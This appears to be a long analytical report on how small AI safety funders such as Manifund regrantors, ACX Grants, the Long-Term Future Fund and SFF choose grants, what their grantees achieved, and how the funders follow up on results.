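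Regrantors also say that they are filling gaps, mostly outside technical research. Neel Nanda wrote that the $70,000 blogging fellowship had "fallen through the cracks of the existing funding ecosystem" and that he did not think other funders had seen and rejected it. Larsen and Lauren Mangla both said that Lightcone had trouble getting money from the usual funders. Other funders had overlooked the fellowship, but Lightcone is well known, so those who don't fund it have probably decided against it, and only a grant to Lightcone is likely to be contrarian.

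Large funders and companies dominate other agendas. Arb estimates that more than 500 people, mostly paid by the AI industry, work on improving models' behaviour through repeated rounds of training. It lists the funders of research on removing dangerous knowledge from models as Coefficient, the MacArthur Foundation, the British and Canadian government institutes and AI companies. Three Manifund regrantors gave about $29,000 to a project on removing knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The project was probably new to most funders, although they already knew about this kind of research.

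### How fragile the numbers are

Reclassifying one organisation can change the result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute counts as policy in the tables above because it now concentrates on policy and public communication, although it helped to found the field of agent foundations. Moving its $1.6 million to theory would raise theory's share of SFF's technical money from 26% to 40% and cut the effective number from 4.4 to 3.8. At Manifund, theory's entire share comes from the two grants from Larsen and Leech.

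Specialists do not agree on the categories either. A postdoctoral researcher who published a rival list, *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, warned that it was probably biased towards the areas he knew best. A finer list makes almost every portfolio look more diverse, so effective numbers can be compared only when they are based on the same list.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) table shows that most of its grants are also for general support, so recipients can spend the money on any of their projects and change direction later. For these grants, the agenda describes what the organisation was known for, not necessarily what the recommenders wanted to fund.

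The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on rejected applications. If Coefficient funds little agent foundations work, its staff may have turned down good proposals, or theorists may have expected a refusal and applied to SFF instead. In the second case, the two portfolios would differ even if both funders judged every proposal the same way. A cleaner test would give both kinds of judge the same applications and compare their choices. Lightcone Commons could run this test for each research agenda, using the applications it imports from other funders.

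## What became of the projects that regrantors and public grant rounds funded?

Scott Alexander has collected updates from most of his ACX grantees, an outside reviewer has searched for what early Long-Term Future Fund grantees produced, and Manifund has described its own best and weakest grants. These accounts suggest that small grants often lead to real work and sometimes to lasting organisations. There is much less evidence that the funders were right to fund projects others would have rejected.

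### How ACX Grants chooses

Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants, a success rate of about 6%. Volunteers with expertise in fields such as biology, forecasting and AI reviewed a shortlist of proposals from Alexander's readers, discussed it with the rest of the team and helped choose the final list. Alexander says he turned down many good ideas because the team could not study them closely enough, had complicated conflicts of interest or did not have enough money. Proposals that are hard to assess are therefore at a disadvantage, as they are with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's overloaded recommenders.

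The grants Alexander listed in 2025 range from $5,000 to $150,000 and total about $1.6 million. Around a tenth of that went to five projects related to AI safety. The largest of these grants, $65,000, went to Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group. Another, for $5,000, pays for the computing power to generate about 5,000 novels in which AI turns out well, in case training on them makes future models behave better. Alexander had proposed the idea in a blog post as a joke.

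The round is separate from the Long-Term Future Fund, but it adds fewer new judges of AI projects than that separation implies. The fund volunteered to judge all AI-related applications to the first round, according to passages from Alexander's blog reproduced in *Long Term Future Fund*. Habryka, one of the fund's managers, was one of three AI evaluators in 2025.

### What grantees said after one year

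In 2022, Alexander asked his first cohort, chosen in late 2021, to rate their progress out of ten, with 5 meaning "about as well as expected". The average was 6.5, Astral Codex Ten reported. Of the 33 published scores, 24 were above 5, four were exactly 5 and five were below 5. Alexander could not tell whether applicants had been too modest in their original plans, were exaggerating their progress or had really done better than expected. He was not sure he had learned much, because most projects had no decisive results yet.

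According to later updates, of the five projects that rated themselves below 5 out of 10, three had failed or faded within three years, one was still running, and the team behind the other had stopped replying. A low rating was therefore a useful warning, though a high one didn't guarantee that a project would last. A team building software to check the design of drug trials gave itself 10 out of 10, then switched to AI safety research after GPT-4 came out.

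Several grantees also went on to receive grants from the FTX Future Fund during that first year. These were much larger than Alexander's own grants, so he thought that drawing attention to the projects might have been the programme's most important result.

### Successes, failures and missing replies

Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers 73 projects: the 40 from the first cohort after three years and 33 from the 2024 cohort after one. Most entries are in the grantees' own words, with comments from Alexander. He marks 17 projects, 13 of them from the first cohort, whose grantees sent no update, though many grantees said his request went to spam. Where he could, he looked for public evidence of what the grantees who sent no update had done.

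The table sorts all 73 by what the updates and Alexander's comments reveal.

| Outcome | 2021 cohort | 2024 cohort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the funded work, or built something that still runs | 17 | 13 | 30 (41%) |
| Still working towards a result | 6 | 11 | 17 (23%) |
| Original plan failed, faded or was dropped | 10 | 5 | 15 (21%) |
| Too little public information to judge | 7 | 4 | 11 (15%) |

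Some of these choices are debatable, and the standard for the first row is low. That row includes a paper on public attitudes to deliberately infecting volunteers in vaccine trials, which Alexander liked, though he could not say whether it would change anyone's mind. Some failures also had good consequences. A political candidate lost an election and now works at an AI policy think tank. Two grantees returned their money, one after finding that his research would take more work than the programme could pay for.

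Counting only the projects whose grantees replied would make the results look better than they were. Among projects whose grantees did not reply but whose outcome is known, four out of ten had failed, compared with 11 out of 52 among the rest. These numbers are small, and a missing reply does not always mean failure. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that one project with no reply, on modelling global disasters, had led to a peer-reviewed paper.

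Seven of the 73 grants were wholly or partly for AI safety, and all seven belong in the first row. One paid for the job interviews of a graduate student who now leads AI safety research at a university. Another helped a newcomer who now runs the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. Two supported the Australian lobbying effort that became Good Ancestors. The other three went to a workshop on defining the boundaries of agents, the Tarbell fellowship for AI journalists and the training organisation Apart.

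A perfect record from seven grants is encouraging, but three sent no update, and the successes are mostly people finding jobs and organisations staying open. It is hard to tell from the updates whether any of the resulting research was important. Good Ancestors has the clearest achievement. It was the only nonprofit to give oral evidence to an Australian Senate inquiry on AI, where Google, Microsoft and Facebook also testified. Alexander thinks its influence on the government goes a substantial way towards justifying the money spent on all ACX Grants. He is wary of this judgment because lobbyists are good at sounding successful and politicians at making people feel heard.

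### Was $3 million well spent?

Alexander estimates that the first two rounds of ACX Grants cost about $3 million. To roughly check their value, he calculated what an investor would have earned. Startups that began with the grants were worth about $50 million, and a very early investor usually gets about 5% of a company, which would be $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants went to would-be startups. If the other four-fifths, which were charitable, did equally well, they were worth another $10 million, for a total of about four times the cost.

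The calculation assumes that the charities did as well as the startups, which is the most important part of its answer. The startup figure is also uncertain. Much of it comes from one company, and Alexander's notes give a range of $50 million to $100 million based on old valuations. He treats the result as a "sanity check".

He also reported that grantees had improved conditions for 30 million farmed fish, helped create thousands of jobs in Rwanda and other poor countries, and saved between a few dozen and a few hundred lives in Nigeria through better care at birth. He was leaning towards continuing, though he did not think the case for it was obvious. He ran the 2025 round soon afterwards.

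Alexander found that people with recognised credentials usually did better than small, scrappy startups, which weakens the case that small funders will discover neglected talent. Innovate Animal Ag, one of the most successful grantees, had a founder from Yale and Google and already had money from Open Philanthropy. Exceptions included the prediction market Manifold, which began with $20,000 from ACX Grants and whose founders went on to create Manifund. Alexander also found that when he had liked an idea but doubted it would lead anywhere, he was almost always right to doubt it.

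A commenter objected that this comparison could reflect how Alexander chooses. If he is better at recognising ability in people with familiar credentials, the credentialed people he picks will do better on average than the others he picks, even if the pool contains equally able people without such credentials. In that case, a funder should look for judges who can recognise those people, which is what regranting tries to do. The grantees' results alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

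### The early Long-Term Future Fund

The best outside review of small AI safety grants is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), which covers two early rounds of the Long-Term Future Fund, from November 2018 and April 2019. By the time of the review, recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched Google and two community forums for each grantee, mostly without contacting anyone, and compared what he found with the grant's aims. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest.

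| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30–40%. The rate in his table is slightly higher, with 11 of the 23 grants (48%), and 41% of the money, doing at least as well as expected. If all six grants with little information succeeded, the rate would be 74%. He first assumed those grantees had produced nothing, but when he followed up on some of them, he learned of work that was unpublished or hard to find. The uncertainty is even larger in dollars, because these six grants account for more than a third of the money.

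The standard of success is again modest. Sempere published two of his assessments as examples. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, though he could not tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000, stayed open until 2020 and then moved online. He rated that grant as successful as expected, relying largely on the organiser's own account.

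He found the overall success rate disappointing at first but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The rate alone cannot show whether it was, because hits-based giving depends on how large the successes are. Sempere's categories record whether a grant beat expectations, but not by how much.

Grantees who had already done similar work did much better. Sempere suggests a model in which people first pursue an idea for free and get paid later, though he acknowledges that it has trade-offs. The model would help funders avoid failures, but it would exclude people who cannot afford to work unpaid.

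These results also come from a committee, whose managers chose the April 2019 grants through a mixture of independent votes and discussion (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019). The results cannot show whether one enthusiastic person deciding alone would have chosen better. The fund also changed a great deal afterwards.

Nobody has published a similar review of the fund's later grants, although individual grants have been discussed. In 2022 the fund gave $100,000 to Lone Pine Games for a video game about the stop-button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. In a reply included in *Review of Past Grants*, the manager who evaluated the grant said he probably would not make it again, partly because the project had not produced high-quality work and partly because money had since become scarcer.

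### Manifund's hits

Manifund cites its successes as evidence for the whole programme, arguing that a few successful grants can justify the spending on all the others. It asked an AI assistant to rank its past regrants and took six entries from near the top of the list. One entry combines two grants, so the table has seven rows. The last column gives a judgement of whether most informed funders would have declined the project at the time.

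| Project | Regrant | What it paid for | Other support at the time | Contrarian? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000, 2023 | Testing a new approach to interpretability | No money yet, but respected researchers endorsed it | Unlikely |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500, 2023 | Early work on an interpretability game | None | Unclear |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000, 2023 | Six months of interpretability research | None mentioned | Unclear |
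| Rob Long | $7,200, 2023 | Five weeks of research on AI consciousness | None mentioned | Unclear |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000, 2023–24 | More of the founder's time for covering China and AI | Subscriptions and his consulting income | Possibly |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, 2023 | Early growth of an eight-person organisation | $2 million from two large funders | No |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000, 2024 | Consultants to help write 3,600 questions on dangerous knowledge | None mentioned | Unclear |

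Several of these projects did very well. Neuronpedia dropped the game and built open-source tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Bloom released a widely used software library and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and did a welfare evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. WMDP became the standard test for research on removing hazardous knowledge from models. Apollo has grown to about 40 people and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

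The seven projects, all from before the 2025 cycle, received about $741,000. Regrantors gave away roughly $3.1 million in 185 grants before that cycle, so nearly a quarter of the money in grants old enough to judge went to projects on the list of hits. This is a good record if the list is fair, but Manifund chose the list while raising money, and the ranking came from an AI model used to find the best grants.

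### Early, overlooked or contrarian?

The ChinaTalk grant is the most plausible example of a contrarian grant. Joel Becker, who led the funding, wrote that philanthropists were afraid of projects involving China, partly because they lacked expertise and partly for political reasons. Jordan Schneider was running the newsletter part-time on $35,000 a year. It later reported on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media, and several larger funders now support it. But there is no record of a funder considering ChinaTalk and rejecting it.

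Long's project was unusual, but there is no sign that any funder had rejected it. Becker found that Long, a leading expert with good contacts at AI companies, was unsure whether to even ask them for a desk and access to their models. Becker paid for Long's time so he could do the research rather than apply for jobs. A large foundation might also have funded the project if somebody had suggested it.

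Timaeus was new, but it was not a contrarian choice, because people who knew the field already liked it. In Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Austin Chen recalls that everyone thought Timaeus and Apollo were obviously good, but regrantors hesitated over whose budget the money should come from.

Becker's account of his choices suggests why contrarian grants may be rare. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, he says regranting made him examine his reasoning more carefully, partly because he had to choose between projects that did not already have social approval. Having to make such choices encourages exploration. But he also did not want to look foolish in front of his professional peers, and that worry could make a regrantor avoid projects those peers would mock.

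### The weaker grants

Manifund also discussed three regrants that it thought suited the programme less well. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, although larger funders already supported Epoch. Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a European policy group that Richardson feared was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders.

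Richardson also worried that Epoch's benchmark might help companies improve their models, which would make the grant harmful as well as redundant. But Chen stressed that Manifund was not calling any of the three a bad grant. He thought other funders could have made them instead, and noted that most were large sums from very busy regrantors to organisations that already had money.

Gleave replied that SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money and was one of very few groups with any influence on European policy. Hendrycks replied that his publication had existed for only two weeks and that WMDP, a grant with similar characteristics, would have been a fairer example. WMDP later appeared on the list of hits. A regrantor's grant to a project close to their own work can therefore turn out well, though a donor who wanted to support that work could have given to it directly.

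Manifund judged these three grants by how well they fitted the programme, before their results could be known, so none is a documented failure. The hits and the weaker grants together account for about 42% of the money from before the 2025 cycle. To learn how often regrants fail, a donor would need the same scrutiny of the other 58%.

### Did the Timaeus grant grow 53-fold?

Timaeus began as a plan for six months of research. After the regrants in August 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 that autumn, and both regrantors and the Fund gave it more in 2024. Coefficient Giving gave it grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received $160 million, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date.

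Manifund (2026) treats this history like the growth of a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times what it raised. On that basis, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's whole regranting programme had cost.

The calculation leaves out dilution. When a startup raises more money, it issues new shares, so each earlier investor owns a smaller part of the company. Manifund assumes that funders buy the same share of a project's impact each year but does not reduce the earlier funders' share when later ones buy in. If each year's funders bought 20%, the rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would each cut the 2023 funders' share by a fifth, leaving them with 0.8³, or about 51%, of their original share. The gain would fall from 53-fold to about 27-fold, and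 the regrants would be worth $3.9 million, which would no longer cover the programme's cost.

The result depends just as much on how much of Resolution's grant Timaeus deserves credit for.

| Share credited to Timaeus | Value without dilution | Value with 20% sold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8M | $2.0M |
| 20% | $7.6M | $3.9M |
| 50% | $19.1M | $9.8M |

Manifund considers 20% a conservative estimate of Timaeus's share of the credit for Resolution, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. Allowing for dilution, the regrants would repay the programme if that share were at least 27%. Nobody has a good way to settle whether the share is 20% or 30%, so the claim that this one grant paid for everything is plausible but unproven.

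An investor's return also doesn't measure how much difference a donation made. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found other money. If so, the regrants let it start several months earlier and gave it more financial security, but most of what it did afterwards would have happened anyway. Manifund argues that a few months could be very valuable, citing a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead when it fully automates its research. That is a reasonable argument for fast grants, but it would need a separate estimate of what those months were worth.

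More seriously for the diversity claim, this method counts a grant as a success when a large funder later agrees with it, so it can't show that a contrarian bet was right. It would give no credit to a project that was right but never became popular, and a high score to one that became popular for bad reasons.

The research itself would be better evidence. The original grant was meant to test whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing, and Richardson thinks Timaeus has shown that it is. He cites many papers and support for the agenda's central idea, that networks go through abrupt changes during training. But he works for Manifund, calls his opinions "low-confidence" and says he was not well placed to judge the agenda's chances. Interpretability researchers with no stake in the grant could judge its results more convincingly.

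### The applicants who were turned down

None of these reviews compares grantees with rejected applicants, so none can show how much the funders' choices or money achieved. For example, if 60% of a fund's grantees completed their projects, but so did 55% of the applicants it narrowly rejected, the fund either chose little better than chance among similar proposals or paid for work that would mostly have happened without it.

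A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested asking rejected applicants whether they had made progress anyway. Alexander could start with the 612 applicants rejected in 2025. He would have to record who found money elsewhere, especially for the 2024 round, because Manifund let applicants without a direct grant seek investors through an impact market.

The other funders could do something similar. Manifund's unfunded proposals are public, so a reviewer could search for what became of them, as Sempere did for the grantees. EA Funds could use the Long-Term Future Fund's numerical scores to compare projects just above the funding threshold with those just below it. It could also check what became of the rejected proposals that only one manager had scored at 4 or 5, to test whether lone supporters were right.

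## Do part-time grantmakers check what their grants achieved?

Outside reviews of small grants are rare, partly because the funds collect little information about results. Part-time grantmakers mostly check what a grant achieved when the recipient asks for more money or when someone volunteers to write a retrospective.

Proper follow-up requires an aim stated at the start, a date for checking it, a report, someone to read it, and a consequence. If Priya gets $30,000 for six months of research, she might promise a draft paper by June. Her funder would read it in July, then decide whether to renew the grant and how far to trust the next recommendation from the mentor who vouched for her. She could describe almost anything as a success if she hadn't stated an aim, and nobody would have much reason to read her report if no decision depended on it.

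| Fund | When grantees report | Who reads it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF | Never to SFF, though the payer may ask | Nobody at SFF | A largely new panel judges any new application |
| Manifund | Every six months and at the end, if Manifund asks | Anyone, if the grantee posts it publicly | Repayment of unspent money, or no further grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | At least some sent progress reports | Fund managers | Renewal or refusal |
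| ACX Grants | When Alexander emails them a form | Alexander and his readers | Alexander decides whether to run another round |
| Lightcone Commons | No duty announced | Later evaluators, if the project reapplies | Success or failure in a later round |

### What each fund asks for

SFF recommends grants, and other organisations pay them. SFF (2026) tells applicants that it requires no reports and generally does not track what grantees do after a grant, although the paying organisation may set its own requirements. Most SFF grants are for general support, so many grantees have no specific aim to report against.

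Manifund has stronger formal rights. Its *Grant Agreement* (2026) requires grantees to get written permission before substantially changing a project, and to send progress reports and a final report if Manifund asks. If progress is unsatisfactory, Manifund can demand money back, but only what is unspent. The grant has no end date and runs until the grantee marks the project complete, so it can stay open indefinitely if the grantee abandons the project without saying so.

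That copy of the agreement covers a $719 grant from Neel Nanda for Seer, a software library for interpretability research. The grantee described the project in one sentence, in the past tense, and left the questions about goals and spending blank. That little paperwork is sensible for $719, but it gives a reviewer nothing to check the result against.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers received progress reports from at least some grantees. In a public write-up of one grant, for a master's degree, they gave their reasons and doubts, then used the grantee's report to describe the outcome. The managers have since moved on to other work. Parikh wants the Transformative AI Fund to earn its own reputation, so its team has little reason to review the old fund's grants.

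Alexander relies on an emailed form, and he can miss successes as well as failures. He admitted on Astral Codex Ten that he had overlooked a project he funded to replicate psychology papers. It had been running for years and had tested eleven papers, and Vox had written about it.

Even when a report arrives, the funder may not be able to judge it. One company sent Alexander a technical update on its attempt to make eggs and sperm from other human cells. The only evaluator he trusted to understand it had recently started a competing company. Another grant paid for a campaign to introduce approval voting in Seattle. The city council put a rival reform on the same ballot, which narrowly won. Alexander could not decide whether to call that a success.

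### Closing reports on Manifund

Sean Peters, a software engineer in Australia, asked for $32,000 to spend three months moving into AI safety, and Joel Becker funded the whole request in September 2025. About eight months later, Peters posted a closing report on the project's Manifund page, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*.

Peters's report is useful. He describes a published research note on how well AI systems carry out cyberattacks, which drew on a study with ten professional security practitioners. He says an earlier line of work never led to a finished product and the project overran. He also breaks down the spending across this grant and a second one from Becker. The items listed for the cyber research add up to about $75,000, but Peters gives the total as about $70,000. Rounding could explain the difference, but nobody asked about it on the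 page, which shows no reply from Becker.

The report mentions the $150,000 in bridge funding that Becker had already given Peters's new organisation, Lyptus, so it came too late to influence his next decision. Becker had instead relied heavily on his colleagues' opinions to check the work. When he made the grant, he wrote that his original comment on Peters "continues to stand up well today".

Rob Long also wrote a final report on his AI consciousness grant. Manifund quotes the report, in which he calls the money "absolutely clutch". Two reports are too few to show how often grantees write them. Both also came from people who went on to found organisations, and disappointed grantees have less reason to write one.

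Nobody seems to have published a count of Manifund's closing reports. At five minutes per page, checking all 88 projects from the 2025 cycle would take about seven hours. The person counting could record whether each project has a report, how long after the grant it appeared and whether a regrantor replied. They would also need to ask grantees whose projects are still listed as open whether work has stopped.

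### Why grantmakers rarely look back

Many of these judges work part-time for little or no pay. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* describes the 20 or so people it chose in 2022 as volunteers. Manifund launched its programme without paying regrantors, partly because it suspected that the FTX Future Fund's payments had created bad incentives. Becker enjoyed regranting but called it a "time-suck" in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators a 2% fee, but the fee comes from new grants. Evaluators earn nothing directly for studying old grants, though doing so might persuade funders to trust them with more money.

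When a panel's members change, it can lose what they knew about past grantees. Zach, the recommender who wrote *SFF is very suboptimal*, says nobody at SFF is responsible for following an applicant from year to year. He also says most recommenders have never done the job before and lack information about applicants that professional grantmakers have. A changing panel brings in new opinions, but the people who approved a grant may never learn that it failed.

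Publishing criticism is also awkward in a small field. One commenter told Zach that his post had damaged SFF's reputation and that a private note might have been better. Another recommender from the same round endorsed the criticisms but held back their main concern because SFF had suggested waiting until it settled its policy in September. Criticising a colleague's research by name is presumably harder still. However, one commenter could not recall any foundation's grantmaker publishing a similar critique of their employer, so temporary judges may be freer to speak than permanent staff.

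Manifund has published some mild criticism of its own grants. Richardson noted that Gavin Leech's 2024 review of AI safety research got about half as many upvotes on the forum LessWrong as the 2023 edition, and that a glossy version planned for policymakers never appeared. Richardson would still have endorsed the grant had he known the outcome in advance, but Nanda, who had helped fund the review, was less convinced that it had been a particularly good grant. An assessment this short takes little time to write and compares the results with the plan.

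### What a review costs

Five hours of review at $100 an hour costs $500, which is a much larger share of a small grant than of a big one.

| Grant | Review cost as a share of the grant |
|---|---|
| $719 | 70% |
| $5,000 | 10% |
| $32,000 | 1.6% |
| $100,000 | 0.5% |

In Manifund's 2025 cycle, grants of $5,000 or less made up about 9% of the money, so a funder can skip most small grants and still check most of the spending. The 20 largest projects received about 78% of the money. Reviewing those 20 and a random quarter of the other 68 would take 37 reviews and cost $18,500, or 0.9% of the money granted. Reviewing all 88 projects would cost $44,000, or 2.2%.

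Checking a random quarter of the smaller projects would give only a rough estimate of how many failed. If five of those 17 projects had failed, the failure rate among all 68 could plausibly be from about 10% to 50%. Repeating the check for three years would narrow the margin of error from about 19 percentage points to 11. That would be enough to notice a serious problem with the programme's small grants, but not to compare individual regrantors.

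A donor also needs to compare the cost of a review with the money it could redirect. Suppose the donor is about to give a regrantor another $200,000. Reviewing five of that regrantor's earlier $5,000 grants would cost $2,500, which is 10% of the old grants but only 1.25% of the new budget. The review is worth its cost if it makes the new spending even slightly better. Five hours is usually enough to find out whether a promised paper exists, but finding out whether it matters could take much longer.

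### Is reapplying enough of a check?

Funders could reply that they already check results when grantees return for more money. The applicants gather the evidence, and the funder has a reason to read it because they must decide whether to give more. Becker's grants to Peters and Lyptus worked this way. He gave $32,000, then $41,000, then $150,000, and could stop at any stage. SFF also makes past grantees submit a new application each time.

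This check misses grantees who don't reapply, such as a student who has used a travel grant or a researcher who gave up and took another job. The projects that do reapply are probably doing better than average, so a funder who sees only those will overestimate how often its grants succeed.

Reapplying also tests the grantee more than the recommender. If a recommender backs five projects that quietly close, none will reapply, and a later panel will learn nothing about the recommender's judgment. When a project does reapply, the main account of what the last grant achieved comes from an applicant who wants another one.

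### What large funders do

A large foundation can write more follow-up into its contracts. Under the Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms and Conditions*, a grantee that has not made meaningful progress should explain why and describe how it will get back on track. The foundation must approve in writing any change to the targets or milestones. Manifund's agreement also requires permission for major changes, but a grantee that has fallen behind doesn't have to explain why unless Manifund asks for a report.

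Coefficient Giving's clearest advantage is that a full-time employee who recommended a grant may still be there when it comes up for renewal, and can remember what the grantee promised. Coefficient has also looked back at whole causes, such as criminal justice reform, but it has no such benchmark for AI safety. Remembering the original grant would therefore help its staff notice a missed milestone more than it would help them judge whether the research reduced risk.

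Public funders also struggle to show what their money changed. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, has proposed ways to study the returns on American research spending. Its *Research Agenda* states that evaluators rarely, if ever, establish with enough rigour what would have happened without a particular funding decision. Small funds could catch up with large ones on basic reporting fairly cheaply, but copying large funds would not show them what would have happened without their grants.

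### Writing down predictions

The easiest improvement would be for judges to record what they expect from a grant when they make it. Manifund already asks applicants on its project form how their project might fail. Peters, for example, worried about being isolated in semi-rural Australia and having several new fields to learn.

Regrantors sometimes record their own worries too. When Adam Gleave gave SaferAI $100,000, about a quarter of his total budget, he wrote on Manifund that rapid growth under inexperienced leaders would probably strain its management. He added that the team planned to try a narrower focus over the next six months. A reviewer could check after six months whether it had done so.

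Gleave gave no probability, so nobody can score his judgment. A common scoring method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0, so lower is better. A 70% forecast that SaferAI would narrow its focus would have scored 0.09 if it did and 0.49 if it did not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a regrantor made three predictions for each of 15 grants, a donor would have 45 results to judge them by, many of them within a year.

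Regrantors could still get good scores by predicting only easy things, such as whether a grantee will hold a planned workshop. It would help if several people answered the same questions, including at least one who declined to fund the project. Comparing their answers would show whether the enthusiast knew more than the sceptic, which matters most for a contrarian grant.

### Rewarding good judges

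In its early funding request to Open Philanthropy, Manifund planned to increase the budgets of regrantors who performed well. That required someone to judge their performance, but Manifund then had a team of two, one of whom spent about 30% of his time on another company. For 2026, Manifund proposes top-ups for regrantors who are "making exciting grants". Staff can tell whether a grant is exciting when it is made, but its results may take years to appear. Top-ups based on excitement could therefore reward regrantors who share the staff's tastes.

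SFF adjusts its speculation grantors' budgets more formally, based on how highly judges in a later S-process round value their grants. SFF (2025) reports that their combined budgets have grown from $4 million to about $20 million. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka encourages funders to give more to direct grantors, who can make grants between rounds, if evaluators later rate those grants highly. Both systems can change a grantor's budget in response to past grants, but they rely on the opinions of other judges, who may rate a project before it has produced much.

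### Using AI models and outside reviewers

Funders already use AI models for some of this work. Alexander found an AI summary helpful for understanding the progress of a gel meant to heal the brain after a stroke. Manifund used Claude to rank its past grants, and in June 2025 it announced an AI grant evaluator called Manival in *The Fox Says*. SFF's software suggests improvements to recommenders' notes, using a checklist of seven features that made past notes useful. This helps recommenders explain their choice of grants, but not check what the grants achieved.

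Having a model search for the promised results of all 331 Manifund regrants would cost much less than paying a person to do it. But the model would tend to favour famous projects and miss private or unpublished work, as Sempere's own searches did at first. It would be more useful for listing the grants with no visible result, so that a person could contact those grantees, than for ranking the successes, which people usually hear about anyway.

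An outside reviewer can be blunter than a colleague, but it is hard to find one who understands the work and has no ties to the people involved. Even Sempere had to leave out five grants. A reviewer from a neighbouring academic field might have fewer conflicts but would need more than five hours per grant.

Better records would make such reviews easier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already tells applicants that it may share their proposals with other funders who want to evaluate the work retroactively, so those funders could see what applicants originally promised. Lightcone Commons plans to let evaluators in later rounds read earlier comments about an applicant if the commenters made them broadly visible. If it also asked each returning grantee for a paragraph on what the last grant achieved, a new evaluator could compare that paragraph with the earlier comments in a few minutes.

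## Do weak projects stop sooner when there are many funders?

Small, short grants can stop weak projects sooner because funders must often decide whether to continue them. But having many funders can keep weak projects going longer, because a team refused by one funder can apply to the others. A simple model shows how strong each effect is.

### Applying again every year

Suppose a project has spent its first one-year grant and asks every funder for another each year. The funders decide independently, and each backs a weak project 20% of the time and a good one 60% of the time. If the project has a probability P of getting enough support each year, it lasts P/(1 − P) more years on average.

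| Funders | Further years, weak project | Further years, good project |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Three, any one is enough | 0.95 | 15 |
| Six, any one is enough | 2.8 | 243 |
| Six, two must agree | 0.5 | 23 |

With six funders instead of one, a good project is practically safe, but a weak one lasts 11 times as long. Three funders give good projects much of the same protection without keeping weak ones going as long. With three, a good project has a 72% chance of lasting five more years, compared with 8% under one funder, and a weak project has only a 3% chance.

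The last row is closer to the case of an organisation with several staff, which one small grant cannot support. Weak projects last longer with six funders, but most of that extra time disappears when a project needs two backers, and good projects still usually survive.

Shorter grants also help weak projects stop sooner. Counting the first grant, a weak project lasts 3.75 years on average with one funder who makes three-year grants and never stops them early. It lasts 3.8 years with six funders making one-year grants, and 1.9 years with six making six-month grants. Many funders can therefore stop weak projects sooner than one long-term funder, but only if their grants are much shorter.

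Few projects have six independent funders to ask. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers wrote in *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* that for much technical safety research, the fund was the most obvious place to apply and sometimes the only one. They were seeking donations, but the fund has since closed, and its successor has not yet built a track record.

### Apart Research

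Apart Research runs weekend hackathons for people new to AI safety and helps the best teams turn their results into papers. According to an early copy of its 2025 appeal, it had raised about $680,000 in the previous year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* lists a $161,280 grant from Open Philanthropy in January 2025, which would be about a quarter of that total.

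Apart Research's money was due to run out in June 2025. It asked for $954,800 to keep eight staff for a year, and said it needed at least $238,700 to continue its research and events for three months.

In a forum thread, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, Apart explained what had gone wrong. It had confidently expected a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Apart said the manager handling its application ranked it second among their grants, but the fund could not afford a grant that large. Apart also felt that Open Philanthropy had not reviewed its work in much depth or given it a chance to answer doubts. Apart blamed itself for expecting its income to keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024. Neither funder gave its own reasons in the thread.

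Four Manifund regrantors then gave $115,000, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo. Ngo thought that hands-on experiments were probably the best form of outreach in AI safety and that Apart ran them very well. Apart's Manifund campaign raised about $135,000, or 14% of its goal, though Apart also collected donations elsewhere.

Apart survived at about half the size. Its chief executive, Esben Kran, became chairman and stayed on as interim chief executive while building a for-profit sister company. Apart began looking for his replacement. By November, it had about four full-time staff. It had organised five hackathons since June, one with more than 1,000 participants, and had a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

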